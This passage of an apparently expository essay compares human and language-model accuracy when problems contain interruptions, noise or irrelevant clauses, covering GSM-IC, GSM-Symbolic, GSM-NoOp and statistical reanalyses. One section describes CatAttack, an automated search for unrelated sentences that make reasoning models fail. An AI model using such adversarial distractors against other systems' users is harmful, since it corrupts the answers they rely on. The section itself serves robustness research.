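In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students keep their place in a repeating cycle of seven steps, ordered by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. The screen showed a letter and a digit that differed in colour, font and position. At the U step, students typed "u" if one of the characters was underlined and "i" if it was in italics. At the N step they judged whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and at the R step whether the coloured character was red or yellow. Each step had its own pair of keys, so the experimenters could tell from each keypress which step the student thought came next. They could then separate sequence errors, where a student did the wrong step, from wrong answers at the right step.

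About every six steps, a box replaced the task and the student had to type a short code into it. Typing a four-character code took 4.4 seconds on average, and typing a two-letter code took 2.8 seconds. On the first step after the longer interruption, students made sequence errors 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. After the shorter interruption, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The error rate was back to normal by the second step. Wrong answers at the right step did not become more frequent, so the interruption disrupted students' memory of where they were but not their ability to do each step. Students slowed down only slightly after the longer interruption, taking 3.0 seconds for a step instead of 2.7, and showed no reliable delay after the shorter one, so they often carried on in the wrong place without noticeable hesitation.

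How large this effect is depends on the measure. The longer interruption tripled the rate of sequence errors, but the share of steps that students chose correctly fell by four percentage points, from 98.2% to 94.2%. The odds ratio is about 0.30, the same as for the invented model in the earlier table that lost ten points.

The absolute rates also depend on how the experimenters ran the task. They asked students who scored above 90% in a block to go faster, which probably produced some errors, and they replaced nine participants whose accuracy was too low. Students probably didn't make errors because they forgot the rules, since a sheet with the rules for each step lay beside the computer throughout. In the experiment with longer interruptions, individual students' rates of sequence errors ranged from 0 to 18%. These differences were moderately consistent from one block to the next, so sequence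 errors are not purely random slips.

### The memory-for-goals model

A common explanation for such errors is the memory-for-goals model. Altmann and Trafton (2002) tested it with a computer simulation of how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle that later featured in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*. A goal here is a mental representation of an intention to do something, such as the next step of a task. The model works as follows:

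1. Goals in memory have different levels of activation, and the most active goal controls what the person does.
2. Activation decays over time unless the person keeps bringing the goal to mind.
3. During an interruption the person attends to something else, so the goals of the original task decay.
4. Afterwards the person has to reactivate the right goal, with the help of any available cues. This takes time, and sometimes the person retrieves the wrong goal.

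*Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later addition to the model that explains how people choose the next step. People remember the steps they have just done and separately know the order of the steps. They retrieve the most recent step and look up what follows it. But memories of recent steps fade faster than memories of older ones, so after an interruption the two are closer in strength and easier to confuse. Suppose a student is interrupted after doing N and then R, and the next step is A. If she retrieves N as her last step, she will do R again.

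This fits the errors Altmann and colleagues recorded. Without an interruption, students were more likely to skip a step than to repeat one, but after the longer interruption they more often repeated one. The shorter interruption produced the same tendency, but too weakly to be reliable.

Decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2.8-second interruption took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that while a person attends to one step, some activation spreads to the next, and that an interruption stops this spread by drawing attention away. What people do during the interruption seems to matter less. Students who typed letters that were also responses in the main task lost their place about as often as students who typed digits, which were not.

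### Longer and more frequent interruptions

Longer interruptions can cause many more errors. Radović and Manzey (2019), in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, gave an eight-step task of the same type to students in Berlin and analysed the results of 65 of them. During interruptions, the students watched a series of numbers and had to respond whenever one matched the number two places earlier, which made it hard to rehearse their place in the task. They made sequence errors 6.8% of the time after 6-second interruptions and 22.3% of the time after 30-second ones, compared with roughly 1 to 2% without an interruption. About half of the students had learned the steps with an acronym, which shortened their learning time but did not reliably reduce their sequence errors after interruptions.

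Hirsch and colleagues tested shorter interruptions on a six-step task. The 42 students in their analysis made sequence errors 7.3% of the time after interruptions of 2 or 4 seconds and 1.5% of the time without them. The order of the steps was visible at the top of the screen during the task, but the students had to remember how far they had got. Error rates did not differ significantly between 2-second and 4-second interruptions, though the experiment was only large enough to detect big effects.

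One of their results contradicts the model. Under the model, each completed step leaves another memory that competes with the rest, so resuming should get harder as the task goes on. But students were slowest to resume before the third step, and quicker before the fourth. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that students divided the six steps into two groups of three, and that remembering a completed group helped them find their place.

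Error rates also depend on how often people are interrupted. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, interrupted a five-step task by having students classify ten letters as vowels or consonants. Students had 24, 72 or 214 interruptions over the session, depending on their group. Among the 89 students analysed, those with 24 interruptions made sequence errors on 13.7% of resumptions, compared with 4.0% for those with 214. A similar gap appeared when the researchers compared only the first 23 interruptions in each group, which suggests that practice alone does not explain the difference.

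The researchers tested two competing theories. According to the memory-for-goals model, frequent interruptions make people retrieve the goals of the task more often, which should strengthen those goals in memory and improve performance with and without interruptions. According to the other theory, people who expect interruptions prepare for them, which hinders them when no interruption comes. The results favoured the second theory. On uninterrupted tasks, the most frequently interrupted students took about 1.46 seconds per step, while the other groups took between 0.97 and 1.11 seconds. However, they did not make more sequence errors on these tasks, where every group's error rate stayed below 1%.

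Skill at a task may not protect people from errors after an interruption. In a 2017 study by Altmann and Hambrick, as PsyPost reported, 224 people did a procedural task in two sessions on separate days. Altmann thought that, other things being equal, a more practised person who performs the steps faster will remember them less accurately after an interruption.

| Experiment | Interruption | Sequence errors after it | Sequence errors without it |
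|---|---|---|---|
| Altmann and colleagues | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Altmann and colleagues | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 2 or 4 seconds | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Radović and Manzey | 6 seconds | 6.8% | about 1–2% |
| Radović and Manzey | 30 seconds | 22.3% | about 1–2% |
| Radović and colleagues, 24 interruptions | ten letters | 13.7% | under 1% |
| Radović and colleagues, 214 interruptions | ten letters | 4.0% | under 1% |

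The tasks differ, so the rows do not form a single scale, but they make it hard to speak of one human error rate under interruption. Someone could cite 22.3% to excuse a model's errors or 4.0% to condemn them.

Neither figure would be a good benchmark for how models handle altered problems. An interruption makes people lose their place in a task, whereas the models that answered 185 to the problem about Oliver's kiwis misjudged what the remark about size required. A model's earlier steps also stay in its input, but the students had to rely on memory. Some students avoided this by keeping a finger on a key to mark their position. Radović and Manzey excluded them for it, as did Radović and colleagues. That was reasonable in research on memory, but people compared with a model that writes out its steps should also be allowed to keep a record.

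### Background speech

Background speech makes people worse at recalling ordered lists, a well-known finding that psychologists call the irrelevant speech effect. In a typical experiment, people see a series of digits or letters one at a time and then reproduce them in order. They make more mistakes if they hear speech in the meantime, even though the experimenter has told them to ignore it and nothing they hear will come up in the test.

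In *Acoustic Masking in Primary Memory*, Colle and Welsh (1976) showed students lists of consonants on a screen, either in quiet or while a voice read aloud in German, which the students did not understand. The students recalled the lists less accurately with the voice in the background, although it could not have hidden the letters or distracted the students through its meaning.

Later experiments narrowed down which features of speech disturb recall. Loudness makes little difference within an ordinary range, and steady noise has little effect. A series of different syllables disturbs recall more than one repeated syllable. Jones and Macken (1993), in *Irrelevant Tones Produce an Irrelevant Speech Effect*, found that tones of changing pitch also disturb recall, so the effect is not limited to speech.

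The two main explanations both start from the fact that people silently repeat the list to themselves. The first is that speech enters the short-term store for sounds that holds the list, and interferes with the items there. The second is that people automatically register the order of changing sounds, which interferes with keeping the list in order. The second explanation more easily accounts for why tones have an effect and why a repeated syllable has so little.

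Background speech resembles the changes made to a model's input in that both add irrelevant material the solver cannot switch off. But they seem to cause errors for different reasons. Foreign speech disrupts list recall even though the listener understands none of it, whereas the remark about the small kiwis misleads because its meaning suggests a reason to subtract. A passage of German in the middle of the problem would be a closer counterpart to the speech experiment, and few people would expect it to make a reader subtract anything.

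The meaning of background speech matters more when the main task is to understand a text. Martin, Wogalter and Forlano (1988), in *Reading Comprehension in the Presence of Unattended Speech and Music*, found that speech people could understand interfered with their reading more than speech they could not. This is somewhat closer to a text-only model's situation, but the reader can still tell the words on the page from the words they hear.

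### Surplus numbers in word problems

Education researchers have given pupils problems much like the one about the kiwis. Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) reviewed this research in *Word problems* and reported that irrelevant information lowers accuracy. They attributed this to pupils' belief that they have to use every number in a problem. Textbooks encourage this belief because they generally imply that every problem has a solution and that every number in it is relevant.

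In an extreme example, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. Of 97 first and second graders, 76 combined the numbers to get an answer. Pupils also rely on cue words, and may add when they see "more" and subtract when they see "less" without working out what the problem describes.

Older pupils take shortcuts too. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hickendorff, 2021) mentions a question about Brian and Sylvia, who live 17 and 8 kilometres from their school. Asked how far apart they live, experienced pupils tend to subtract and answer 9. But the two could live on opposite sides of the school, as much as 25 kilometres apart.

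These examples suggest that some children solve word problems by picking an operation and inserting the numbers. A model that subtracts the small kiwis could be doing something similar. If so, the similarity to people does not count much in the model's favor, because teachers regard this habit as a failure to understand the problem.

In her own experiment, however, Hickendorff found no significant effect of surplus numbers (p = 0.42), although she had expected them to make problems harder, especially for younger pupils. She gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6 a set of 48 problems, some of which contained a surplus number. In one problem, 684 contestants take part in a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the pupil has to say how many finish. The altered version adds that the contestants came from 10 different countries. For problems that required two operations, each pupil got the same calculation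 with and without the surplus number, in slightly different stories and about a week apart. For one-step problems, the two versions each pupil got had different but closely matched numbers.

| Grade | One step, no surplus number | One step, surplus number | Two steps, no surplus number | Two steps, surplus number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 18.5% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 35.1% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
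| 5 | 65.1% | 57.6% | 49.6% | 44.6% |
| 6 | 75.6% | 73.1% | 64.1% | 58.1% |
| All | 48.8% | 45.0% | 35.6% | 32.2% |

Although the difference was not significant, accuracy was lower with the surplus number in every grade, for both one-step and two-step problems. These eight comparisons are not independent evidence, because the same pupils and calculations recur across them.

The test could easily have missed a drop of three or four points. There were only eight problems of each type, they varied in difficulty, and the analysis had to allow for the possibility that one set was harder than another by chance. When Hickendorff compared one-step with two-step problems without surplus numbers, even a 13-point gap was not significant (p = 0.081). It became significant only in a larger analysis that included the problems with surplus numbers. The safest reading is that surplus numbers of this kind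 had at most a modest effect on these pupils.

Hickendorff's results still conflict with the studies in which surplus information clearly lowered accuracy. She points out that Dutch schools teach mathematics largely through realistic situations, so her pupils may have met a wider variety of problems than pupils elsewhere. She also used only one surplus number per problem. Daroczy and colleagues warn that studies of word problems are hard to compare because they differ in the age of the pupils and the type of problem.

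The content of the surplus information probably matters too. In the cycling problem, countries are a different kind of quantity from contestants, and nothing in the story suggests subtracting them. The five small kiwis are the same kind of thing as the other kiwis, and the "but" before them can suggest subtraction. A pupil could easily ignore the 10 countries and still subtract the small kiwis. So we can't infer from either Hickendorff's results or the captain's age problem how well people would do on GSM-NoOp, the problem set that includes the kiwi problem.

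Many of these pupils were not yet competent solvers. Hickendorff's third graders solved only about a fifth of the one-step problems even without surplus numbers. Her sixth graders, who come closest to a competent group, lost 2.5 points on one-step problems and 6 on two-step ones when surplus numbers were added. Adults might do better than these sixth graders because they have had more practice at ignoring useless detail, or worse because they have had more years to learn that questions rarely contain numbers for no reason.

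Despite these gaps, surplus numbers are much closer than interruptions or noise to the changes made to models' inputs, because they alter the problem itself. Researchers could give GSM-NoOp to people and change only how they record the answer.

### Familiar questions with a wrong detail

Adults can also miss a change in the question itself. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. This is called the Moses illusion, and later experimenters have reproduced it with many other questions.

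People miss the wrong name only if it is plausible, and they notice the mistake if the question is about Nixon. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), in *Moses Beats Adam*, found that Moses fooled people more often than Adam did, and they attributed this to Moses being closer in meaning to Noah. Moses and Noah are both old men in the Old Testament who receive instructions from God and have a famous story involving water.

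Helpfulness cannot fully explain why people answer "two". People often say the wrong name in conversation, and a helpful listener answers the question the speaker meant to ask, so "two" might not be an error. The same could be said of a model that reads the kiwi problem as a request to leave out the small ones. However, Reder and Kusbit (1991), in *Locus of the Moses Illusion*, told participants that some questions contained a wrong detail. In one condition participants had to point out such questions, and in another they had to answer as if the detail were correct. Those who had to point out the wrong details still missed many of them.

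Reder and Kusbit's results favoured the explanation that people compare the question only loosely with what they remember and accept a match that is good enough. The two other explanations they considered were that people fail to take in the name, or fail to recall the right one. Loose matching is usually a sensible way to read, because checking every word against memory would take a lot of time and most questions don't contain a wrong name.

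The Moses illusion is probably the best evidence for the reply that people fail on altered inputs too. In it, adults who are not tired or interrupted, and who have the relevant knowledge, answer an altered question as if it were the familiar version. If a model does the same with a well-known puzzle, that error alone does not show that the model lacks the knowledge or ability to answer correctly. The illusion is also evidence that competent solvers do not always notice a change that matters.

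It is less helpful for the kiwi problem, because people who fall for the Moses question overlook a detail that should change their response, whereas a solver who answers 185 acts on an irrelevant one. Loose reading would explain the first error but might protect against the second, since a careless reader could skip the remark about the small kiwis altogether. The Moses question also requires only recalling a fact and checking a name, so its error rate is not an estimate of how often adults go wrong when an altered detail changes the steps of a calculation.

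## Language models tested with irrelevant or altered text

Much of the evidence for brittleness comes from tests that had no human participants. Experimenters add or change text in a problem and compare the models' accuracy before and after. Some also say what a person would have done with the same text, without testing any people.

### An irrelevant sentence in each problem

The basic finding is older than chatbots. Marcus points to a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford University, who found that distracting sentences misled the question-answering systems of the time. Shi and colleagues later tested language models on arithmetic. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, and generated many versions of each with one irrelevant sentence added. They named the result GSM-IC. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire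 will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Jessica is 24 either way. (Anyone who works out the father's age will find that he was 14 when Claire was born, so the sentence is odd as well as irrelevant.)

The experimenters used code-davinci-002, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, more than any other model. When the model wrote out its steps, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Any change to the text was likely to cause some decline, because they had picked problems that at least one of their methods already solved.

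Even with the best of the basic methods tested, in which the model first splits a problem into smaller ones, it solved every altered version of only 18 of the 100 problems. That is about 19% of the 94 problems it had solved without distractors.

People would score low by this count too. The experimenters used 4,000 altered problems, an average of 40 versions of each original. A solver who got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). The fall from 95% to 72.4% is a better measure of the distractors' effect.

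Simple remedies recovered part of the loss. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Having the model solve each problem several times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 88.1%, or to 93.4% when the model also split up the problems. With 20 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct for up to 99.7% of problems. Many of the errors therefore varied from one attempt to the next, as passing slips would, and did not reflect a fixed inability to solve the problem.

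Shi and colleagues cited psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, less accurate. A later, better-known paper made less cautious claims about people.

### GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp

GSM8K is public, so its problems may have been in the models' training text. To get around this, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with slots for the names and numbers and rules for filling them (for instance, the answer must be a whole number). They filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 new problems, called GSM-Symbolic, that need the same steps as the originals. They tested 25 models and showed each one eight other problems with worked solutions before every question.

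GSM-NoOp adds an irrelevant clause to these problems, such as the remark about Oliver's small kiwis. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
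| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models' accuracy, but the irrelevant clause lowered it for all of them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, which means it made about seven times as many errors. Even o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, made about three times as many.

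Some of these errors are harder to excuse than the one about the kiwis. In another problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper for $19. The question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. If the listed prices were last year's, the answer would be higher than $291, so $261.90 is wrong on either reading.

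Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that models tended to turn any mention of a discount into a multiplication, whatever the context. They took this as a sign that models convert statements into operations without understanding them.

They then tested whether examples would help. In one version, all eight worked solutions came from the same template as the question, without the irrelevant clause. A model could have followed those steps and ignored the extra clause, but the models in the main comparison did no better than before. Some weaker models improved a lot. In another version, the eight examples came from other GSM-NoOp problems, each with a solution that ignored an irrelevant clause. This did not help Llama3-8b, and Phi-3 got slightly worse. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that an example containing irrelevant information improved accuracy on GSM-IC.

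Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from these results that the models' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logic. The experiment with eight examples fits this conclusion poorly, because a solver that matches patterns should do very well when it has just seen the right pattern eight times. The result fits better with models that detected the new clause and treated it as requiring an extra step.

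Marcus took the drop as confirmation of his view, held since 1998, that standard neural networks cannot reliably reason abstractly. He expects progress to require combining them with programs that manipulate symbols, as algebra does. He also anticipated the reply that anybody can make a mistake. He wrote that defenders of language models always dismiss individual errors, but that these errors are too broad and systematic to dismiss.

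He is right that an error that recurs across models and problems is not a passing slip. But solvers can also make systematic errors because they consistently read the question differently from the person who wrote the answer key. The main dispute now is whether that happened in GSM-NoOp. For the tests that changed names and numbers, the question is instead whether accuracy fell much at all.

### New names and numbers

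In a blog post, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) argued that much of the variation in the GSM-Symbolic scores was ordinary chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. Its score on a set of 100 problems then has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. Over 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported a gap of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79.1%, and found it interesting that the scores varied at all. In fact this was *less* variation than the simple calculation predicts, probably because a model tends to get all versions of an easy problem right and all versions of a hard one wrong.

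Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores varied more when they made problems harder by adding clauses that matter to the answer, and suggested that pattern matching was becoming more difficult. The same formula explains this result too. Because p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, scores will vary more whenever accuracy falls from, say, 90% towards 50%, however the solver reaches its answers.

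Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model's average had really dropped. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better.

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper, accepting that their results would not be significant under these assumptions but rejecting the assumptions. They argued that a solver that has really understood a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so its success is not like the toss of a weighted coin. They gave the example of a pupil who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones, and who would score exactly 50% every time on a test with ten of each.

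This is a good reason to look at individual problems as well as averages. It would help to know how often a model that solves the original problem also solves the renamed version, which Gemma2-9b did not always do. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant in a footnote that people vary too, though they believe the variation is "extremely small" on such simple questions, especially with scratch paper. They may well be right, but they offer no data, and without a measure of human variation we can't tell whether a model's variation is unusual.

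Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Their analysis allowed each template to have its own difficulty, which Ivanova and colleagues could not do because they lacked results for individual problems. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new problems. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if no model were really worse on the new problems. After a correction for this, only phi-2 still showed a significant drop.

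The other models may also have gotten worse. Nineteen of the 20 had lower accuracy on the new problems, and the average loss was about 5 points. A true loss of this size in one model is hard to detect with only 100 original problems for comparison. Many of the models come from the same few families, so their results are not independent, but a small general decline still seems more likely than none.

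Długosz and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original scores, which differed from theirs by up to 27 points on the new problems. One reason may be a mistake in the original table. For the new problems, Mirzadeh and colleagues list 25.6% for both Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, but Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7% and 22.8%. The original table also lists 74.6% for both versions of Llama3-8b, but the repeat found 47.4% and 69.9%. If these duplicate scores are mistakes, one of the three significant drops that Ivanova and colleagues found is not real, and neither is the one significant gain.

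### Larger numbers

The new problems also required harder arithmetic, which has little to do with reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that in the one template shown in full, the original problem has a total of 62, but new versions draw the total from between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations in this problem correctly 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. This gap of 4.5 points is almost as big as the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

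Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and dismissed this possibility, arguing that the range of numbers had not grown much and that models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. They found that Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. But if a problem takes four calculations, these rates imply that the model would get all four right about 96% of the time on the original problems and 93% on the new ones.

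Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in both sets and confirmed that those in the new set are generally larger. After they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models that had shown one.

They also had these eight models write a short program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. In the ordinary test, phi-2 had fallen from 60.0% to 39.7%. When it wrote programs, it scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new ones. It could evidently work out which operations the new problems needed about as well as it could for the old ones, and its difficulty was in doing the arithmetic.

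Other models seemed to fail for different reasons. gemma-2b could handle the new problems when the worked examples first listed the given quantities, which suggests that it had been mixing up what each number referred to. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns learned in training. Llama-3-8B had trouble with the new formats themselves. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% when the experimenters only reworded the examples, and it often gave no answer. These explanations rest on a few prompts and remain guesses until someone examines the models' internal workings, but they make it unlikely that one explanation fits all of the models.

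Larger numbers are harder for people too. A pupil who reliably adds 14 and 9 will make more mistakes with 347 and 286, but those mistakes wouldn't mean that she had stopped understanding addition. In a fair comparison, the grade-school student whom Mirzadeh and colleagues imagined would also have to work with the larger numbers.

### Whether the added clauses are irrelevant

None of this explains the results on GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, and considered it the most interesting part of the paper. Długosz and colleagues did not test it. GPT-4o's 32-point drop is far too large to be chance, and adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some kiwis are small, does not make the arithmetic harder.

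The main objection to GSM-NoOp comes from pragmatics, the study of how people infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Listeners assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters. If a customer asks a grocer for the price of ten apples and adds that two of them are bruised, the grocer will take this as an unstated request for a discount. Pupils who try to use every number in a problem show that school problems strengthen this expectation. Someone who reads that five of the kiwis were small may therefore infer that the questioner wants to leave them out. On this view, the answer 185 is a reasonable guess about an unclear question.

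In March 2026, experimenters reran the test to measure how much of the drop comes from unclear questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so the experimenters had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a new irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Of these clauses, 945 were usable. With all 945 included, accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as in the original study.

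The experimenters then had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, sort the clauses into irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 to be truly irrelevant. On these 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Some of the discarded clauses were clearly bad distractors. In one, a review had confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which changes how many points he scored. The remaining clauses include a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer, and a statement that four of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls.

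This is good evidence that GPT-4o and the two newer models can ignore some kinds of irrelevant clauses. With 117 problems and an accuracy around 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 points, or somewhat more because many problems share a template. The test was therefore large enough to detect a drop of 30 points, but it could have missed a small effect.

The result is much weaker evidence that the models' errors on the *other* clauses were reasonable. The experimenters discarded nearly 88% of the items, using language models to decide which ones. If a clause leads language models to do an unnecessary subtraction, it may also lead a language model to call the clause ambiguous. Removing such clauses would then remove the problems that expose the weakness. Claude Opus wrote the clauses, and was also one of the judges and one of the models tested.

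The two judges also agreed rather poorly, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus kept 36%. If the kappa refers to the decision to keep or discard a clause, these figures imply that Claude Opus also kept nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the judges mostly differed in how strict they were. The result was also the same with either judge's selection, which makes the poor agreement less of a problem.

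More seriously, no people judged the clauses. GPT-5.5 discarded a remark that some items "were on sale for €12 each" last month, but kept one about unpaid days a man called Luis took off in an earlier month. Many readers would probably consider both irrelevant to a question about the present. The problem about Liam's school supplies also mentions past prices, and o1-preview's answer to it was wrong however the problem is interpreted. So some clauses that a model would call ambiguous may be clear to people.

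The kept clauses may also be less tempting. People are unlikely to subtract siblings from a number of children, because the siblings are still children and, unlike in the kiwi remark, nothing in the sentence suggests taking anything away. A clause can be tempting without being ambiguous, so removing tempting and ambiguous clauses together cannot show which property caused the errors.

Experimenters could settle this fairly easily by asking one group of adults to solve the problems and another group whether the extra clause should affect the answer. If nearly everyone in the first group answered 190, the pragmatic argument would fail for that problem, because people know the conventions of conversation and would still have ignored the remark.

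The scoring can also penalize a good answer to an ambiguous problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues and the experimenters who did the rerun took the last number in a model's response as its answer, so a model that wrote "190, or 185 if you leave out the small ones" would have received no credit. This may be the best possible answer to an unclear question, and a teacher would probably give a pupil full marks for it.

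### Sentences about cats

The pragmatic argument is much weaker when the added text is unrelated to the problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for short texts that, when added after any mathematics problem, make a model more likely to get it wrong. One of these is "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives". It contains no number, and no sensible reader would think the questioner wanted it used in the calculation.

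The researchers found distracting sentences with CatAttack, an automated method that generates candidates, tries them on a model and improves them over several rounds. To save money, they ran this search on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper and weaker model than the ones they were targeting. They then added the successful sentences to problems for DeepSeek R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, and for a smaller model derived from it. Many of the sentences caused these models to give wrong answers too.

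According to *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, and the attack as a whole increases that chance by over 300%. Elsewhere, the paper describes the models as more than 300% likely to go wrong, which could mean that errors tripled rather than quadrupled. Either way, the size of the problem depends on how often the models failed without the added text. If a model's error rate rises from 2% to 8%, its errors quadruple, but it still solves 92% of the problems. This is a very different kind of failure from GPT-4o's on GSM-NoOp, where it got more than a third of the answers wrong.

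Rajeev and colleagues also described the added sentences as "irrelevant text that a human would immediately disregard". Readers complained online that the paper gives no data for this claim about people. Some said the claim was unnecessary because the paper could have just reported that the models fail, and that anyone who wants to discuss human performance should measure it. Others thought a comparison with people didn't matter, because the work was meant to warn about a weakness in models that companies may use in finance, law and healthcare.

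Both complaints seem fair. A bank that uses a model to check loan applications needs to know whether an applicant can disrupt it with a stray sentence, even if the same sentence might also disrupt a clerk. But the remark about people makes the result sound like a difference in kind between models and people, and that claim needs a measurement to support it.

One could reply that everyday life already provides the data. One commenter pointed out that people can check a restaurant bill even if a child has drawn cats all over the table, and people manage most arithmetic outside school amid irrelevant information. This argument resembles Cohen's from driving, and it makes it very unlikely that a sentence about cats would cause people to fail a third of the time.

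Everyday experience cannot rule out a small effect. If a remark about cats raised people's error rate from 2% to 4%, nobody would notice it in restaurants. Detecting such a change with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 answers with the remark and as many without it. A modest experiment could collect these from a hundred adults solving 22 problems each, although repeated answers from the same people would require a somewhat larger total. The claim that people would ignore the remark is plausible but untested.

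Such an experiment would still favour people in one respect, because CatAttack selects sentences that fool a language model, and there is no reason to expect them to fool a person. For a symmetrical test, researchers would also have to search for irrelevant sentences that mislead people and then try them on models. They might find that upsetting sentences, or ones that suggest a wrong number, mislead people but leave a model unaffected.

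### What tests without people can establish

These tests still help people decide whether to rely on a model. They measure a particular model's error rate on a particular kind of text, and they show which precautions work. For example, Shi and colleagues found that repeated attempts recover most of the lost accuracy, so an operator could decide whether this is worth the extra computation.

Predicting errors in actual use also requires knowing how common the difficult text is. GSM-NoOp puts a misleading clause in every problem. If only one problem in ten contained such a clause, GPT-4o's scores would imply an overall accuracy of about 92% (0.9 × 94.9% + 0.1 × 63.1%). CatAttack instead measures how a model does when someone is trying to make it fail. A low score there matters much more for a program that reads text from strangers than for one that reads its owner's notes.

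Results like these also go out of date. The scores Marcus relied on come from 2024 models, and by the spring of 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could ignore clearly irrelevant clauses. The unfiltered clauses in the same rerun still lowered accuracy substantially, so the remaining weakness on this type of problem concerns text that is related to the question and *might* matter. Such text is common in real documents, and a model that silently guesses what the writer meant can do harm even when its guess is reasonable, because the user may not find out that it had to guess.

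Tests of models alone cannot measure the gap between models and people, which is the accuracy a model loses minus the accuracy people lose on the same problems. GPT-4o lost 31.8 points on GSM-NoOp. The gap would be 29.8 points if adults lost 2 points on it, but only 1.8 if they lost 30. The scores of the 25 models give no reason to think either result is more likely.

The models' large losses came from more tempting clauses, for which there are no comparable results from people. Hickendorff's research on sixth graders does not fill this gap, because her surplus numbers are much more like the clauses that GPT-5.5 classified as truly irrelevant. Her students lost only a few points when she added a surplus number, and the models lost no more than that on those clauses.

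## Experiments that give people and machines equal conditions

Researchers have to give models and people the same items to measure the gap between them. They have done so with distorted pictures, sentences that contain clauses inside clauses, and puzzles about sequences of letters. Each time, the result depended heavily on how much help, practice or time each side had. Changing these conditions can remove an unfair handicap, but it can also remove the difference the experimenters wanted to study.

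### Distorted pictures

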